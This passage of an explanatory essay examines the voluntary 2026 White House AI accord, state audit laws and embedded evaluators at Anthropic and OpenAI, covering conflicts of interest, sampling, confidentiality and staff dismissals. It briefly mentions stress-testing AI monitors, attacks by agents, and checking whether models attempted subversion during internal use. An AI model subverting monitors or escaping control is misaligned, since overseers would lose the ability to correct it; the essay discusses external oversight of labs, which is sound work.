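On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's proposal and these agreements, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A CNBC report, which Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

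The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Each company picks its own auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see, and a company that fails an audit, or never arranges one, faces no penalty under the accord. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad, since an auditor ordinarily checks whether a company's claims are true or its rules are followed, whereas an evaluator may only test how a model behaves. OpenAI cites its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord, although the programme covers selected questions about training, testing and monitoring, not all of its safety controls.

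The accord has no penalties, but a signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit might still get into trouble under ordinary consumer protection law.

State laws can give audits legal consequences, though California's SB 53 does not require an audit. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let California's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. A developer that failed certification could still release its model, but without that defence.

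That gives companies a reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to shop around. If three bodies offer certificates with the same legal value, a company that wants an easy review will choose the most lenient, and the strict ones will lose business. The Attorney General would have to notice this and withdraw the lenient body's designation, which requires expertise that the state was partly trying to get from the private bodies.

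California's AB 1405, in the form the Assembly considered in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. It would not require any AI company to hire an auditor. A register would help someone reading an audit find out whether the auditor had a record of complaints, but it would do little to show whether the audit was thorough.

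### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays them

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture appears to conflict with those criteria. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work as an evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a critical report could put a much larger commercial relationship at risk, and readers cannot tell whether that risk affected the wording.

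A similar question applies to Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's analysis may well make OpenAI's models safer. It does less to assure the public, though Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still wants to keep its access, which attracts staff, donors and attention, and the company can decline to renew it. Donations also may not pay for large teams. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and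 a public body could assign the evaluators, so that no company could reward a lenient one.

Expertise is also scarce. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Six people can't read everything, but neither can auditors in other fields, who rely on samples. Suppose a company approves 200 tests and releases in a year and skips a required step in ten of them. If the evaluators pick 30 cases at random, they have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 30, they may find none, so letting the evaluators choose the sample can matter more than enlarging their team.

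Confidentiality is a harder problem because the companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of how a model was trained can be valuable to competitors, and some test results could help someone make a weapon. But the same details can be essential to judging a risk. NDTV cites Reuters' reporting that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. If reviewers have the right to report that a redaction weakened a conclusion, readers can discount that conclusion, but they still can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown.

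Even a well-funded auditor with full access may check only that a procedure exists. OpenAI had a monitoring tool in July, but its alert came six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer using a checklist could still have marked monitoring as in place. A better method is to stage a harmless breach without warning the people on duty and time the response. Practical tests answer the objection about paper compliance better than more documents would. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two organizations have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of them.

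### Could an evaluator among the staff report on culture?

An outsider who works in the building for months will learn things about culture that no document contains, such as which objections people make at lunch but not in meetings, and whose approval is a formality. Anthropic has made this easier by encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that bank supervisors place in large banks, though a bank can't choose its supervisor or end the supervision.

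OpenAI's terms make reporting on culture much harder. Apollo's evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless they involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an employee who is afraid to criticise a launch will probably not want her employer to receive a request with her name on it.

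Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is sensible for a claim such as "we ran this test twice", because an engineer may be mistaken and a check against the records would catch the error. But if eight of 20 engineers said they would be afraid to delay a launch, no log could confirm it, so Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI attested to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, and readers would know that something was missing but not that staff were afraid.

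Staff may also have become more wary of evaluators. A few weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", which OpenAI disputed. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral source, used the case to argue against self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

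Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it would give the same explanation if it were punishing employees for candour. Employees who watched colleagues lose their jobs may become more careful about what they say, even without knowing the true reason. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and letting an independent body review the dismissals.

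The evaluators are mostly not trying to assess culture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. The four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI all concern training, models or monitoring. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The same method could cover a company's habits, but the company would have to claim something more specific than a strong safety culture, which an evaluator could not falsify. For example, a company could claim that it answered every written objection to a release in the past year before the release went ahead. An evaluator could then compare the objections with the launch dates and ask the people who raised them.

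Lawsuits may reveal more about a company's safety culture than outside evaluations do. In November, California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a plaintiff can usually demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including those the company would not have put on an approved list. If the case gets that far, Bonta will have to support his claim about culture by pointing to specific decisions.

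### Whether the public should believe the evaluator

An evaluator's favourable report is better evidence than the company's own statement if the evaluator would also have published an unfavourable one. Whether it would have depends more on the contract than on the evaluator's character. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews, five of them favourable. If they can publish without approval, the public sees an even split. If the company must approve publication and allows only one of the unfavourable reviews, the public sees five favourable reviews out of six, even though every evaluator was honest. A published METR review of Anthropic should therefore carry more weight if it didn't need Anthropic's approval.

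The report of 26 August passes this test fairly well. OpenAI could cut confidential details, but the investigators still published findings that embarrassed the company and described the weaknesses of their own work. Readers have good reason to believe the findings about the agents, but no more reason than before to believe OpenAI's account of its own decisions, because the investigators did not examine that account. Companies will be tempted to blur this distinction, and a press release that mentions "independent assessment" may lead people to think outsiders approved everything.

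The public also has to trust that the evaluators are competent and have not grown too close to the company staff they work with. METR and its peers are small organisations, and many of their staff share friends, former employers and beliefs with the staff of AI laboratories. Bank examiners face the same danger, which is one reason for rotating them. A second evaluator could repeat part of the work, perhaps after a year, choosing its own sample. If METR and an organisation less friendly to the laboratories examined the same 30 release decisions and reached the same result, the public would no longer have to rely on METR's independence alone.
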